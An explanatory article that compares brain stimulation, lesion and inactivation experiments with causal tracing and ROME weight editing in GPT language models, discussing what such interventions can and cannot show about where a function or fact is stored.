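# Brain stimulation, lesions and weight editing: what an intervention shows about where a function or a fact is stored

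## Stimulating, lesioning and editing: three interventions and the inferences drawn from them

Neuroscientists learn what a part of the brain does largely by interfering with it. They pass a current through it, destroy it, or silence it for a few hours, then measure how the animal's behaviour changes. Similarly, researchers who study language models now overwrite or remove a piece of a model's internal activity, or change some of its weights (the numbers that training has set), and measure how its answers change. In both fields the aim is often to locate something, such as the neurons that direct the eyes or the weights that hold the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

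An intervention shows that changing a part changed the behaviour. Concluding that the function is located in that part, or that the edited weights store the fact, requires a further inference. This inference has failed often enough in brains that researchers have also tested it on language models and on a microprocessor, whose design is fully known.

### Three ways to interfere with a brain

Recording from neurons shows which ones fire during a behaviour, but not whether their firing causes it. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, gives an example from monkeys. Neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, fire just before a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another. They might drive the saccade, or they might only carry a copy of a command from another area.

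Microstimulation can separate these possibilities. The experimenter passes a current, measured in millionths of an ampere, through a fine electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Early work put the direct reach of a single 40-microampere pulse at up to 0.4 millimetres from the electrode, according to *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons*, but the current also excites nerve fibres that carry its effect further. When Schiller and Stryker stimulated the superior colliculus, the monkey's eyes jumped to the part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons respond, so those neurons could drive saccades. The method's great advantage is that the experimenter can switch the current on and off within a fraction of a second. Its main drawback, for Wurtz, is that the current probably activates groups of neurons that never normally fire together.

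A lesion is the permanent destruction of part of a system, made to see what the system can no longer do. Bell and Bultitude (2018) describe two common techniques in *Methods matter*. A surgeon can remove tissue by suction, but this makes it hard to spare nerve fibres that only pass through the area. Or the experimenter can inject a toxin such as ibotenic acid, which overexcites neurons until they die but can leave those fibres intact. With either technique, the animal needs days or weeks to recover before testing, during which other parts of its brain may begin to compensate.

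Inactivation avoids much of this delay by silencing an area temporarily. Researchers often use muscimol, a drug that acts on the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. It takes full effect in 10 to 20 minutes and wears off after a few hours. Lesions of the superior colliculus had surprisingly small effects. Saccades began late, and for a while their size varied more than usual. When Hikosaka and Wurtz injected muscimol there instead, the speed, size and direction of the saccades changed as well. Wurtz attributes the larger deficit to testing within minutes, before the brain could adjust. However, muscimol leaves little trace of how far it spread.

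All three interventions can have off-target effects, meaning changes in parts that the experimenter did not manipulate. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that, because the brain is so interconnected, silencing one area may cause a deficit by disturbing another. In language models, the counterpart of lesioning and inactivation is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative.

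### How a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in"

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT and most other language models. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", it should give "Paris" a high probability.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("Needle", for instance, may become "Need" and "le"). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. If x is the vector at one position when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

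x + a + m

Here the layer's attention part adds a, and its MLP part adds m. ("MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network.)

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weighted mixture of information from only that position and earlier ones. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights used in much of this research, repeats these two steps through 48 layers. After the last layer, the model takes only the vector at the final position, here "in", and converts it into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

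This design constrains how the model can recall a fact. The model has to move information about the tower from the position of "Tower" to the position of "in", and only attention can do this. Attention cannot read from later positions, so anything the layers add about the Eiffel Tower at "Tower" cannot depend on which of its properties the later words "is in" call for. Experiments are needed to find which layers supply the location, because the design does not determine this.

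### A weight matrix as a memory

One answer starts from the second matrix of an MLP. Call it W. It receives a vector k and returns a vector v:

W k = v

This multiplication can also be read as looking something up in a memory, where k is a key that identifies the subject (the Eiffel Tower) and v is a value that carries properties of the subject. Kohonen and Anderson each described such a linear associative memory in 1972. A single matrix W can hold many pairs at once. The keys form the columns of a matrix K, the matching values form the columns of a matrix V, and W is chosen so that WK is as close as possible to V in total squared error. Recall is exact as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. When there are too many keys to meet that condition, the matrix returns approximate values.

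Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, used this reading to build Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a method for changing one fact in a trained model. It is a form of weight edit, a deliberate change to a trained model's parameters. Suppose the editor wants the matrix to return a new value v* for the key k*. ROME looks for the matrix W′ that satisfies W′k* = v* exactly while keeping the squared error on all the old pairs as small as possible. The solution is

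W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. C summarises which directions the keys of ordinary text tend to occupy. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia articles. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. Λ is a column vector that sets what the edit adds to the output. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name.

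The original matrix W is the best fit to the old pairs, so it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint W′k* = v* with Lagrange multipliers gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels VKᵀ and leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, so the editor does not need the old values. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update, and the constraint W′k* = v* fixes Λ.

For example, let W return (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 3) for the key (0, 1), and suppose these are the only old keys, so that C has no effect. If we want (5, 1) for the key (1, 0), Λ is the gap between the wanted and current outputs, (3, 1). After the edit, the matrix returns (5, 1) for (1, 0) and still returns (0, 3) for (0, 1). But a key that overlaps with the edited one, such as (0.6, 0.8), now gives (3, 3) instead of (1.2, 2.4). In a language model, an edit about the Eiffel Tower can likewise change the facts the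 model gives about subjects with similar keys.

Meng and colleagues compute k* and v* before changing any weights. For the key, k*, they run the model on the subject's name after each of some 50 short random texts and average the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. For the value, v*, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty in this search keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.

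After such an edit to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues prompted it with "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" and it continued with the Vatican. But the formula does not require W to have held the old fact. Wk* is whatever the matrix returned for that key before the edit, and the update adds what is needed to change that output to the new value.

### Causal tracing

To decide which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used a second method, causal tracing. It changes the model's activity during a run and leaves the weights alone. The procedure has three runs:

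1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally, and the researcher saves the vector at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

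The effect of that position and layer is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = p(Paris | noisy subject, one clean vector restored) − p(Paris | noisy subject)

Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where restoring the clean activity brings the answer back. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001.

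Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, Meng and colleagues found that the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject helped most around the 15th layer, where it raised the average to 15.0% and recovered roughly a third of the probability lost to the noise. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so they restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. This also raised the average to 15.0% when the ten layers were centred on the 17th. Causal tracing therefore pointed to a range of MLP layers but could not single out one of them.

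### Four claims that are easy to confuse

An experimenter who has stimulated, lesioned or edited a part may want to draw any of four conclusions about it:

- **Activity here can produce the behaviour.** Evidence for this comes from stimulation that evokes a movement, or from a restored vector or a weight edit that brings out a particular answer.
- **The behaviour fails without this part.** Lesions, inactivations and ablations test this.
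- **This part normally takes part in the behaviour.** Here the experimenter also needs recordings of what the part does when nobody is interfering.
- **This part stores the information.** Support for this has to include evidence about what learning, or training, changed in the part.

A component can produce an output, be necessary for it and normally take part in it without storing the information behind it. Suppose a phone plays a song through a wireless speaker. Another device could make the speaker play the same song by sending it the right signal. Unplugging the speaker stops the music, and the speaker takes part every time somebody plays the song in the ordinary way. Yet the recording is on the phone. A technician could build a circuit into the speaker that plays a different tune whenever the song's opening bars arrive. Listeners would then hear a new song, but the file on the phone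 would be unchanged. A weight edit that works like this is an override, which changes the answer but leaves the original fact in the weights that carried it.

According to *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, biologists usually look for three kinds of evidence that a process underlies a phenomenon. The process should accompany the phenomenon (correlation), blocking the process should disrupt it (blockade), and creating the process artificially should recreate it (mimicry). Showing where a memory is stored takes further evidence. In *The search for a hippocampal engram*, Mayford (2014) imagines that stimulating certain neurons brings your mother to mind. She then phones to say that she has bought a red sports car, and afterwards the same neurons also respond to pictures of red sports cars. Mayford takes these neurons to represent your mother,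 but the engram, the physical change that learning left in the brain, has still not been found. The change that links the car to your mother may be in other cells, upstream of the ones that respond.

Mayford would accept that researchers had found an engram if they identified a change that learning makes in particular neurons, blocked that change and so prevented the memory, induced the change and so created the memory without training, and explained how the changed cells lead to recall. Interventions alone cannot meet all of these conditions. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) similarly regard experiments on molecules and cells as indispensable for learning about causes, but not as a complete explanation of memory.

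Neuroscientists often call a part sufficient for a behaviour when activating it produces the behaviour, but a part is only ever sufficient given the state of the rest of the system. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, Grace Lindsay considers a brainstem structure that researchers had described as necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. A mouse also needs working vocal cords and lungs to cry, and within the brain, chemical signals can greatly alter how the circuits between the stimulated area and the muscles respond. Necessity is conditional too. When an animal manages a task without some area, the area is dispensable under the conditions of that experiment, as *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* cautions, and may still matter under others.

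In causal tracing, a clean vector at "Tower" brings back "Paris" only because the words "is in" are intact and the later layers work normally. When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller, but the overall pattern remained. Language model researchers nevertheless use the same terms as neuroscientists, "necessary" and "sufficient". *Week 5*, an undated page from a Northeastern University course on how these models work, teaches that replacing a component's activity with noise tests whether the component is necessary, and that copying in activity from another run tests whether it is sufficient.

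### The original case for storage in MLP layers

Meng and colleagues made their case first by tracing and then by editing. They built on work from 2021, when Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers act as key-value memories and Elhage and colleagues showed that attention can copy information from one position to another.

The tracing maps showed strong effects in two areas. The first, in the late layers at the final token, was expected because the model produces its answer from there. The second, in earlier and middle layers at the subject's last token, was a new finding, and restoring MLP outputs there had a large effect. To check that the MLPs were responsible for this effect, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector at that token while holding the MLP outputs there to their corrupted values. Vectors restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, whereas vectors restored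 in higher layers kept it. The middle MLPs were therefore turning information that identified the subject into information that helped to produce the answer.

They therefore proposed that the middle MLP layers supply memorised properties of the subject at its last token, that these contributions add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then carries the sum to the end of the sentence. They also hypothesised that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well.

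If an MLP is a memory, it should be possible to write a new fact into it. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests this with an editing method called ROME. Its dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome", with related prompts to distinguish a changed fact from a memorised sentence. A good edit should carry over to paraphrases and leave similar subjects, such as the Louvre, alone. The table compares ROME with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these statements.

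| | New answer beats old on the edited prompt | New answer beats old on paraphrases | Old answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and carried over to paraphrases best around the 18th layer, close to where tracing had found the strongest MLP effects. Editing attention in the late layers led the model to repeat the new statement without applying it more widely. They concluded that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

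This was a reasonable case to make in 2022. Two quite different methods, one acting on activity and the other on weights, had pointed to the same region, and the tests for paraphrases and similar subjects were stricter than those in earlier work on editing. Meng and colleagues also acknowledged limits. ROME changed one fact at a time, in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needed separate edits. The decisive token was sometimes an earlier one in the subject rather than the last, such as "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". In two larger models, attention in the first layers had a more visible effect, which they took as a sign that it might play a larger part in storing facts.

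"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" showed directly that activity in the middle layers can restore an answer, that the middle MLPs contribute to it, and that new weights there can produce a different one. The claim that the original weights in those layers stored the original fact was an inference from these findings, and much of its support came from the agreement between the best layers for tracing and for editing. The claim still became part of the standard account, which Northeastern's course summarizes as "Facts go in MLPs, bindings in attention." However, Hase and colleagues found that edits also succeed in layers where tracing does not place the fact.

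## How an electrical current takes over a brain circuit

To say where in the brain a movement evoked by microstimulation comes from, the experimenter has to know which neurons the current made fire and what happened to the signals those neurons were already carrying. The strong, rapid trains of pulses that evoke whole movements excite neurons beyond a small ball of tissue around the electrode tip, and their effect does not simply add to what the brain was already doing.

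### From the electrode tip to the muscle

A typical pulse in the motor cortex, the strip of cortex that sends commands to the muscles, lasts 0.4 milliseconds, with negative current for the first half and positive current for the second. The inside of a resting neuron is electrically negative compared with the fluid around it, and a negative current outside reduces this difference. If the difference shrinks enough, channels in the neuron's membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical signal that travels along its axon (the output fibre) to other neurons.

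Axons usually fire before cell bodies do. Their membranes have the lowest threshold, and they respond to pulses too short to have much effect on a cell body. A pulse can therefore start a spike in a passing axon even when the electrode is closer to another neuron's cell body.

Natural spikes start near the cell body and travel away from it. A spike that starts partway along an axon travels in both directions. The forward spike reaches the synapses at the end of the axon, as a natural one would. The backward spike travels towards the cell body, and wherever the axon branches, it also travels forward along the other branches. One pulse can therefore reach places with no direct connection to the tissue around the electrode.

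Some axons in the motor cortex run down to the spinal cord, and some of these connect directly to motoneurons, the cells that make muscles contract. Van Acker (2011), in *Cortico-Muscle Encoding*, put the average minimum conduction time from a monkey's motor cortex to its forelimb muscles at 9.6 milliseconds.

One weak pulse rarely moves a limb, because each spike shifts the voltage of the next neuron only slightly and only for a few milliseconds. *Spatial Distribution of Cortical Output Zones Affecting Combinations of Forelimb Muscles* kept the effects of single pulses apart by delivering 15 pulses a second, which left 67 milliseconds for each shift to fade. It usually averaged the muscle activity that followed 500 pulses. At 200 pulses a second the gap is only 5 milliseconds, so the electrode delivers a second pulse before the first has affected the muscle. Each small shift then arrives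 before the last has faded, and neurons that a single pulse could not have fired begin to fire.

### How far the effect spreads

The usual estimate of a pulse's direct reach goes back to work by Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma in 1968. It assumes that the current needed to fire a neuron grows with the square of the neuron's distance from the electrode tip, so that

r = √(I/K)

where r is the radius in millimetres within which neurons fire, I is the current in microamperes, and K is a constant for how hard the neurons are to excite. For a current of 40 microamperes and a K of 250 microamperes per square millimetre, r = √(40/250) = √0.16 = 0.4 millimetres. Doubling the current extends the radius by only about 40%, but nearly triples the volume of tissue inside it.

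The result depends heavily on K, which varies between neurons. *Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues, 2014) cites an assumed radius of 0.1 millimetres for about 10 microamperes. That corresponds to a K of 1,000, at which 40 microamperes would reach only 0.2 millimetres.

A more basic problem is that the formula treats neurons as points, although their axons may run for several millimetres. In 2009 Mark Histed, Vincent Bonin and Clay Reid watched neurons respond to microstimulation using two-photon calcium imaging, an optical method that shows which cells are active. The active cells were sparse and scattered, some of them millimetres from the electrode tip even at low currents. They would have formed a dense cluster around the tip if the current had filled a ball of tissue. The most likely explanation was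 that the electrode had directly excited axons that passed within a few tens of micrometres of its tip but belonged to cell bodies elsewhere. The finding could lead researchers to reinterpret earlier stimulation work, according to Harvard Medical School's *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain*.

The neurons that the current excites directly then excite others. Capaday, Ethier and colleagues (2013), in *On the functional organization and operational principles of the motor cortex*, describe how far activity spreads through the motor cortex of cats without any current. When they used a drug to block inhibition in a small patch, bursts of activity spread about 1.5 millimetres from it, although the axons link points up to 6 or 7 millimetres apart.

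Stimulation also silences neurons. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, implanted grids of 96 electrodes in the motor cortex of three macaques and sent single pulses through one electrode while recording from the others. Pulses of 5 to 50 microamperes evoked spikes in neurons across the whole grid within 12 milliseconds. Neurons then typically fell silent for up to 150 milliseconds. The chance of evoking a spike was highest within a millimetre of the stimulated electrode, but the silence lasted about as long in distant neurons as in near ones. Some neurons fell silent without firing first.

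Yun and colleagues also delivered pulses during the silent period. These pulses evoked spikes as reliably as before, and each one restarted the silence. This suggests how a rapid train of pulses might suppress a neuron's natural activity while still making it spike, but they used at most three pulses in a row and did not test a train of a hundred.

The effects reach other areas of the cortex too. In *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons*, two monkeys had learned to treat stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals, as an instruction to make one of four hand movements. While the monkeys worked, the experimenters recorded from the primary motor cortex and the premotor cortex in front of it. The pulses changed the firing of 61 of 74 recorded units in the motor cortex and 55 of 75 in the premotor cortex (a unit is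 one neuron or a few that the electrode cannot tell apart). Decreases outnumbered increases by 239 to 90. Most increases were small, with fewer than one extra spike per 20 pulses, while most decreases briefly stopped the firing.

An experimenter who saw only the electrode's position and the resulting behaviour could not detect this. If a monkey's arm moves when current enters its somatosensory cortex, the movement might originate in that area, in the motor cortex, or in both.

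### Adding to natural activity or replacing it

When a monkey reaches for a peanut, its motor cortex is already active before the current arrives. Griffin, Hudson and colleagues (2011), in *Hijacking cortical motor output with repetitive microstimulation*, asked whether the activity evoked by the current adds to this natural activity or replaces it. If a muscle is active at level b just before stimulation, and the current on its own would produce level s, then addition would bring the muscle to b + s, while replacement would bring it to s, whatever b was.

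To distinguish between these predictions, Griffin and colleagues needed to stimulate the same site while a monkey used the same muscle to different degrees. In the main task, two rhesus macaques reached for food or a handle in various positions. In other tasks, they bent and straightened their wrists or pushed against a fixed handle. The researchers stimulated 42 sites in the primary motor cortex with half-second trains of pulses, at 200 pulses a second and 60 or 120 microamperes. They recorded the electrical activity that accompanies contraction through fine wires in 24 arm muscles, from shoulder to hand.

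At one site, the extensor muscles, which hold the wrist straightened back, were active at about 295 microvolts when the monkey held that position and only about 53 when it held the wrist bent. Stimulation took them to about 827 microvolts in both cases. With the wrist bent, that was an increase of 774 microvolts. If the current had added the same amount with the wrist straightened, the muscles would have reached 1,069. The effect was clearer still in the flexor muscles, which bend the wrist. Stimulation raised their activity to 358 microvolts when they had been nearly idle, and lowered it to 383 when the monkey had been driving them at about 466.

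Griffin and colleagues found 41 combinations of site and muscle in which stimulation raised activity from one starting position and lowered it from another. When they plotted the levels that stimulation produced from the two positions against each other, the slope was 0.99 and the correlation 0.92, so the levels were nearly equal. The other 557 combinations followed the same rule. If stimulation added to existing activity, a site would have to excite a muscle in one posture and inhibit it in another, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two effects to end at the same level in all 41 cases. The muscles had not reached their maximum, since stronger currents produced more activity.

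Most of the changes were probably too early to be voluntary reactions to the stimulation, such as letting go when the monkey felt its arm move. 96% of them began within 180 milliseconds, the shortest time in which the experimenters expected a monkey to react voluntarily to such a sensation. When the current stopped, muscle activity dropped nearly to zero, and voluntary activity started again only after about 300 milliseconds. If the monkey's own command had continued during the train, muscle activity should have returned to its earlier level. The monkey had evidently abandoned its movement at some point during the train, but the muscle recordings don't show when.

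Griffin and colleagues call stimulation "hijacking" when it blocks and replaces a circuit's natural activity instead of adding to it. They propose that this happens mainly through collisions between spikes. An axon cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so when an evoked spike travelling backwards along an axon meets a natural spike travelling forwards, neither can pass the other and both die out. If the electrode evokes spikes more often than the neuron fires naturally, no natural spike gets through. Complete replacement also requires enough current to take over all the cortical neurons driving the muscle. Inhibitory neurons excited by the current may help silence the rest.

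The muscle recordings are strong evidence that the stimulation replaced the output. How it did so is less certain, because Griffin and colleagues did not record from the cortical neurons during the trains. Overduin and colleagues saw a similar replacement of voluntary muscle activity in two other macaques, so the effect is not limited to one laboratory's animals. However, it depends on the stimulation used. The monkeys in Griffin's experiment could not continue their task during a train, whereas monkeys that received instructions through stimulation of their somatosensory cortex completed more than 73% of those trials.

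If a strong train of pulses hijacks a site, the experimenter learns what the muscles do when the electrode alone drives that site, but not what the site would have contributed to the movement the monkey was making. An edit that overrides a fact in a language model has a similar limit, because the new answer may not show how the model produced the old one.

### The dispute over lifelike movements

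Nine years before the hijacking experiment, Graziano, Taylor and Moore (2002), in *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*, used the same kind of train to propose a new map of the motor cortex. Most earlier experimenters stimulated for less than 50 milliseconds and saw muscle twitches. Graziano and colleagues stimulated for 500 milliseconds, about as long as a monkey takes to reach for something. At one site, 100 microamperes made the monkey close its hand in a grip, turn the hand towards its face, bring it to its mouth and open its mouth. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand started.

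Graziano and colleagues stimulated 324 sites in and around the motor cortex of two monkeys, and 279 produced a repeatable final posture of some part of the body. Sites that moved the arm were arranged roughly by where the hand ended up, with high and low positions at opposite ends of the map. They concluded that the primary motor and premotor cortex together form a single map of the space around the body, in which activity at a site specifies a posture.

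Good evidence suggested that the movements belonged to the monkey's own repertoire. The hand sped up and slowed down smoothly, as in a voluntary reach. It never arrived at the mouth facing the wrong way, and the mouth never closed instead of opening. The full hand-to-mouth movement also survived in weaker form under anaesthesia, so it is hard to explain as something the monkey chose to do.

Other observations in the same experiments show that the movements had little to do with the monkey's goals. A monkey reaching for fruit broke off and brought its hand to the evoked posture, then reached again when the current stopped. If it already had fruit in its hand, the hand still went to the evoked posture before the monkey could eat. When the experimenters put an obstacle in the way, the hand hit it and pressed against it until the stimulation ended, whereas a monkey bringing food to its mouth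 would have moved its hand around the obstacle.

Both sides accept that long trains send a limb to a consistent end point. Van Acker, in the laboratory that reported hijacking, also mapped such end points in two monkeys and again found hand-to-mouth postures next to the face area. The hand took 479 milliseconds on average to settle, so a train much shorter than half a second would often have ended before the posture was complete. The two sides disagree about what the site specifies. It may specify a posture and adjust its commands to the arm's current position, or it may only set a group of muscles to fixed levels of activity. Fixed activity would still bring the arm to much the same posture from any starting point, because the arm would move until the pull of the muscles and of gravity balanced.

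The two accounts predict different muscle activity. If a site specifies a posture, stimulating it should activate the biceps to bend a straight elbow and the triceps to straighten a bent one. Graziano and colleagues tested this at one site with the arm relaxed and held still. With the elbow straight, stimulation activated the biceps and slightly relaxed the triceps. With the elbow bent, it activated the triceps and left the biceps unchanged. This was their best evidence that the cortex did more than set levels of muscle activity.

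Griffin and colleagues found no such switch. The biceps and triceps each showed similar levels of activity whether the elbow was almost fully bent or almost fully straight. The tests differed, since their monkeys were using their arms and Graziano's was not. Still, Griffin and colleagues found constant levels at every site they tested, while the switch in the 2002 experiments came from one site.

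Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, also failed to find it in anaesthetised cats. Stimulating a site activated nearly the same muscles in nearly the same proportions even when the paw started from widely different positions (the average correlation with the pattern from the ordinary hanging position was 0.92). The paw ended about a centimetre from its usual end point on average, but often by a strange route. If it began above the end point, it first fell under its own weight, and from some positions it changed direction or doubled back. The movement looked natural only when the leg had been hanging straight down. Capaday therefore accepts a map of postures but not of movements, and suspects that a controlled movement requires many cortical points to act in sequence.

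Capaday attributes the switch between biceps and triceps to the spinal cord. Bending the elbow stretches the triceps, and the resulting reflex inhibits the biceps motoneurons. The same command from the cortex could then produce different muscle activity in different postures. This is plausible, but cats under ketamine are a poor test of whether the cortex adjusts its commands to posture, because their motor cortex receives no signals about limb position under that drug. Capaday replies that strong stimulation would override those signals anyway.

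Peter Strick, another neuroscientist, objected in 2002 that high currents and long trains might activate tissue far beyond the intended site. Capaday's results count against the concern about long trains. Trains of 50 and 500 milliseconds activated the same muscles in similar proportions, with an average correlation of 0.88 over 23 comparisons. Stronger currents, however, activated more muscles. At four points Capaday also blocked inhibition with a drug, which set off bursts of activity without any current and produced much the same pattern of muscle activity. Which muscles respond therefore seems to depend on the wiring at and below the stimulated point, and not on something peculiar to electricity.

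Overduin and colleagues compare stimulation with natural activity most directly. They recorded from neurons in two macaques that were picking up and moving objects, then stimulated through the same electrodes. They described the muscle activity as synergies, groups of muscles that contract together in fixed proportions. If stimulation uses the site's normal function, the synergy it evokes should be the one that best matches the firing of nearby neurons during voluntary movement. This was true of 26 of 94 units, or 28%, against the 17% expected by chance. Overduin and colleagues conclude that the evoked movements are not artefacts.

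The match is better than chance, but it offers only modest support for that conclusion. Nearly three quarters of the units corresponded best to some other synergy, and only about ten more units matched than chance would predict. In another experiment, long, rapid trains evoked synergies unrelated to those of voluntary movement. Overduin and colleagues point out that the synergies may be organised below the cortex. People who have had a stroke in the cortex keep some or most of their synergies, and stimulating a frog's spinal cord can drive its leg towards a fixed position without input from the brain. A crude signal from the cortex could therefore produce a well-coordinated movement, because circuits further down supply much of the coordination.

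The evidence now favours a limited reading of the 2002 map, as a record of where stimulating each site can move the limb. The muscle patterns probably draw on connections that the animal also uses for its own movements, but the map does not show that the cortex normally produces a movement by activating that site in that way. The movements' lifelike appearance is not enough to show this, particularly since experimenters have evoked similar movements from sensory areas.

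## Behaviours evoked from brain regions that do not normally produce them

Stimulating a sensory area can move the body part that sends it signals. In *Multisensory and Motor Representations in Rat Oral Somatosensory Cortex* (2018), Clemens, Fernandez Delgado and colleagues recorded from the part of the rat's somatosensory cortex that receives touch signals from the mouth. Its neurons responded to puffs of air on the tongue and lip, and more strongly to cold water than to hot. In six more rats, which were anaesthetised, they lowered an electrode 1.5 millimetres into this region and its surroundings and delivered trains of 60 pulses at 200 pulses a second. They raised the current from 10 microamperes until part of the body moved or the current reached 250 microamperes.

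Clemens and colleagues stimulated 40 sites in one rat, and 32 produced a movement. Sites in the mouth region opened the jaw, some at 50 microamperes and others only at 200 or more. When they held the lower jaw open in two experiments, the tongue came out as it does in licking. Sites in the neighbouring paw and whisker regions moved the paw and the whiskers. Clemens and colleagues concluded that the oral somatosensory cortex influences movements involved in eating.

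### Does sensory cortex normally produce movement?

In 2010 Matyas and colleagues evoked whisker movements from sensory cortex and likewise took this as evidence that the area controls movement. If they are right, these movements are not an example of behaviour evoked from a region that does not normally produce it. Researchers call the area sensory because its neurons respond to touch, but the same neurons may also send commands to muscles.

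The current may have opened the rats' jaws directly, through axons that run from the somatosensory cortex down to the neurons that control the jaw muscles. Clemens and colleagues favour this explanation, but the current could also have acted through the motor cortex, as the earlier recordings from monkeys suggest. At 250 microamperes, it may also have spread about a millimetre from the electrode, as far as the next site on the grid.

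To test for a separate route, an experimenter could silence the motor cortex and stimulate the mouth region again. If the jaw still opened, the signal would have a route that bypasses the motor cortex. This would not show that the rat uses that route when it eats. Showing that would require recordings from awake rats in which neurons in the mouth region fire before the jaw opens, even when nothing is touching the mouth. Inactivating the region should then disturb the movement. A rat that cannot feel its food may also chew badly, so the test would have to use jaw movements that do not depend on touch. Clemens and colleagues showed that stimulation in the mouth region can open the jaw, but not whether the region normally does so.

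Eye movements evoked from the primary visual cortex (V1) have a more obvious explanation. V1 is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and each of its neurons responds to a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. When surgeons stimulate V1, patients report seeing a small light, "like a star in the sky" in one description, in the receptive field of the stimulated neurons. A monkey that looks towards that place may simply be looking at something it sees.

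Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, describe an experiment by Schiller and colleagues. Monkeys learned to compare two spots on a screen and look at the one that was larger or had higher contrast. The experimenters then replaced one spot with a current of 15 to 160 microamperes at a V1 site whose receptive field lay in the same place. They changed the background until the monkeys no longer treated the stimulation as a target, and from this worked out that it looked like a small spot, darker than its surroundings.

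V1 also has a more direct connection to the eye muscles. One of its deep layers sends axons to the superior colliculus, which can drive saccades, and monkeys detect the weakest currents when the electrode is in the deep layers. However, in *Depth-dependent detection of microampere currents delivered to monkey V1* (Tehovnik, Slocum and Schiller, 2007), a monkey had to keep its eyes on a spot of light while it detected a train of pulses in V1. It could not have done this task if the current had forced its eyes to move.

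### Animals trained to report stimulation

With enough training, a monkey can report stimulation in areas where it seems to notice nothing at first. *Electrical Microstimulation of Visual Cerebral Cortex Elevates Psychophysical Detection Thresholds* describes a typical task. Four monkeys watched for a faint spot that appeared in one of two quarter-second intervals, each marked by a tone. They earned juice by looking up if the spot had appeared in the first interval and down if it had appeared in the second. Once a monkey knows this rule, the experimenter can replace the spot with a train of electrical pulses.

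In 2007 Murphey and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect electrical stimulation in five visual areas, from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex things such as faces. According to Cicmil and Krug, the trained monkeys could detect currents of about 6 microamperes in V1 and 11 in the inferotemporal cortex. Monkeys notice a strong current in V1 with little training, but need thousands of trials to detect stimulation reliably in the later areas.

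If a monkey in such a task looks up after stimulation of its inferotemporal cortex, it does so because the experimenter chose an upward saccade as the answer. The experimenter could have chosen a lever press instead. The experiment shows that activity in the area can guide behaviour after enough practice. It does not show that the area directs the eyes upwards, or that the monkey normally uses the activity in this way.

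The training also changes the brain. In 2010 Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect currents of 6 to 10 microamperes at small sites in V1. Afterwards the monkeys were worse at detecting real visual stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. When they were retrained on the visual task, their vision there recovered, but they again needed more current to detect the stimulation. Because their vision recovered, permanent damage from the electrode is unlikely to have caused the loss. The recovery suggests instead that becoming more sensitive to the current had made the monkeys less sensitive to natural signals.

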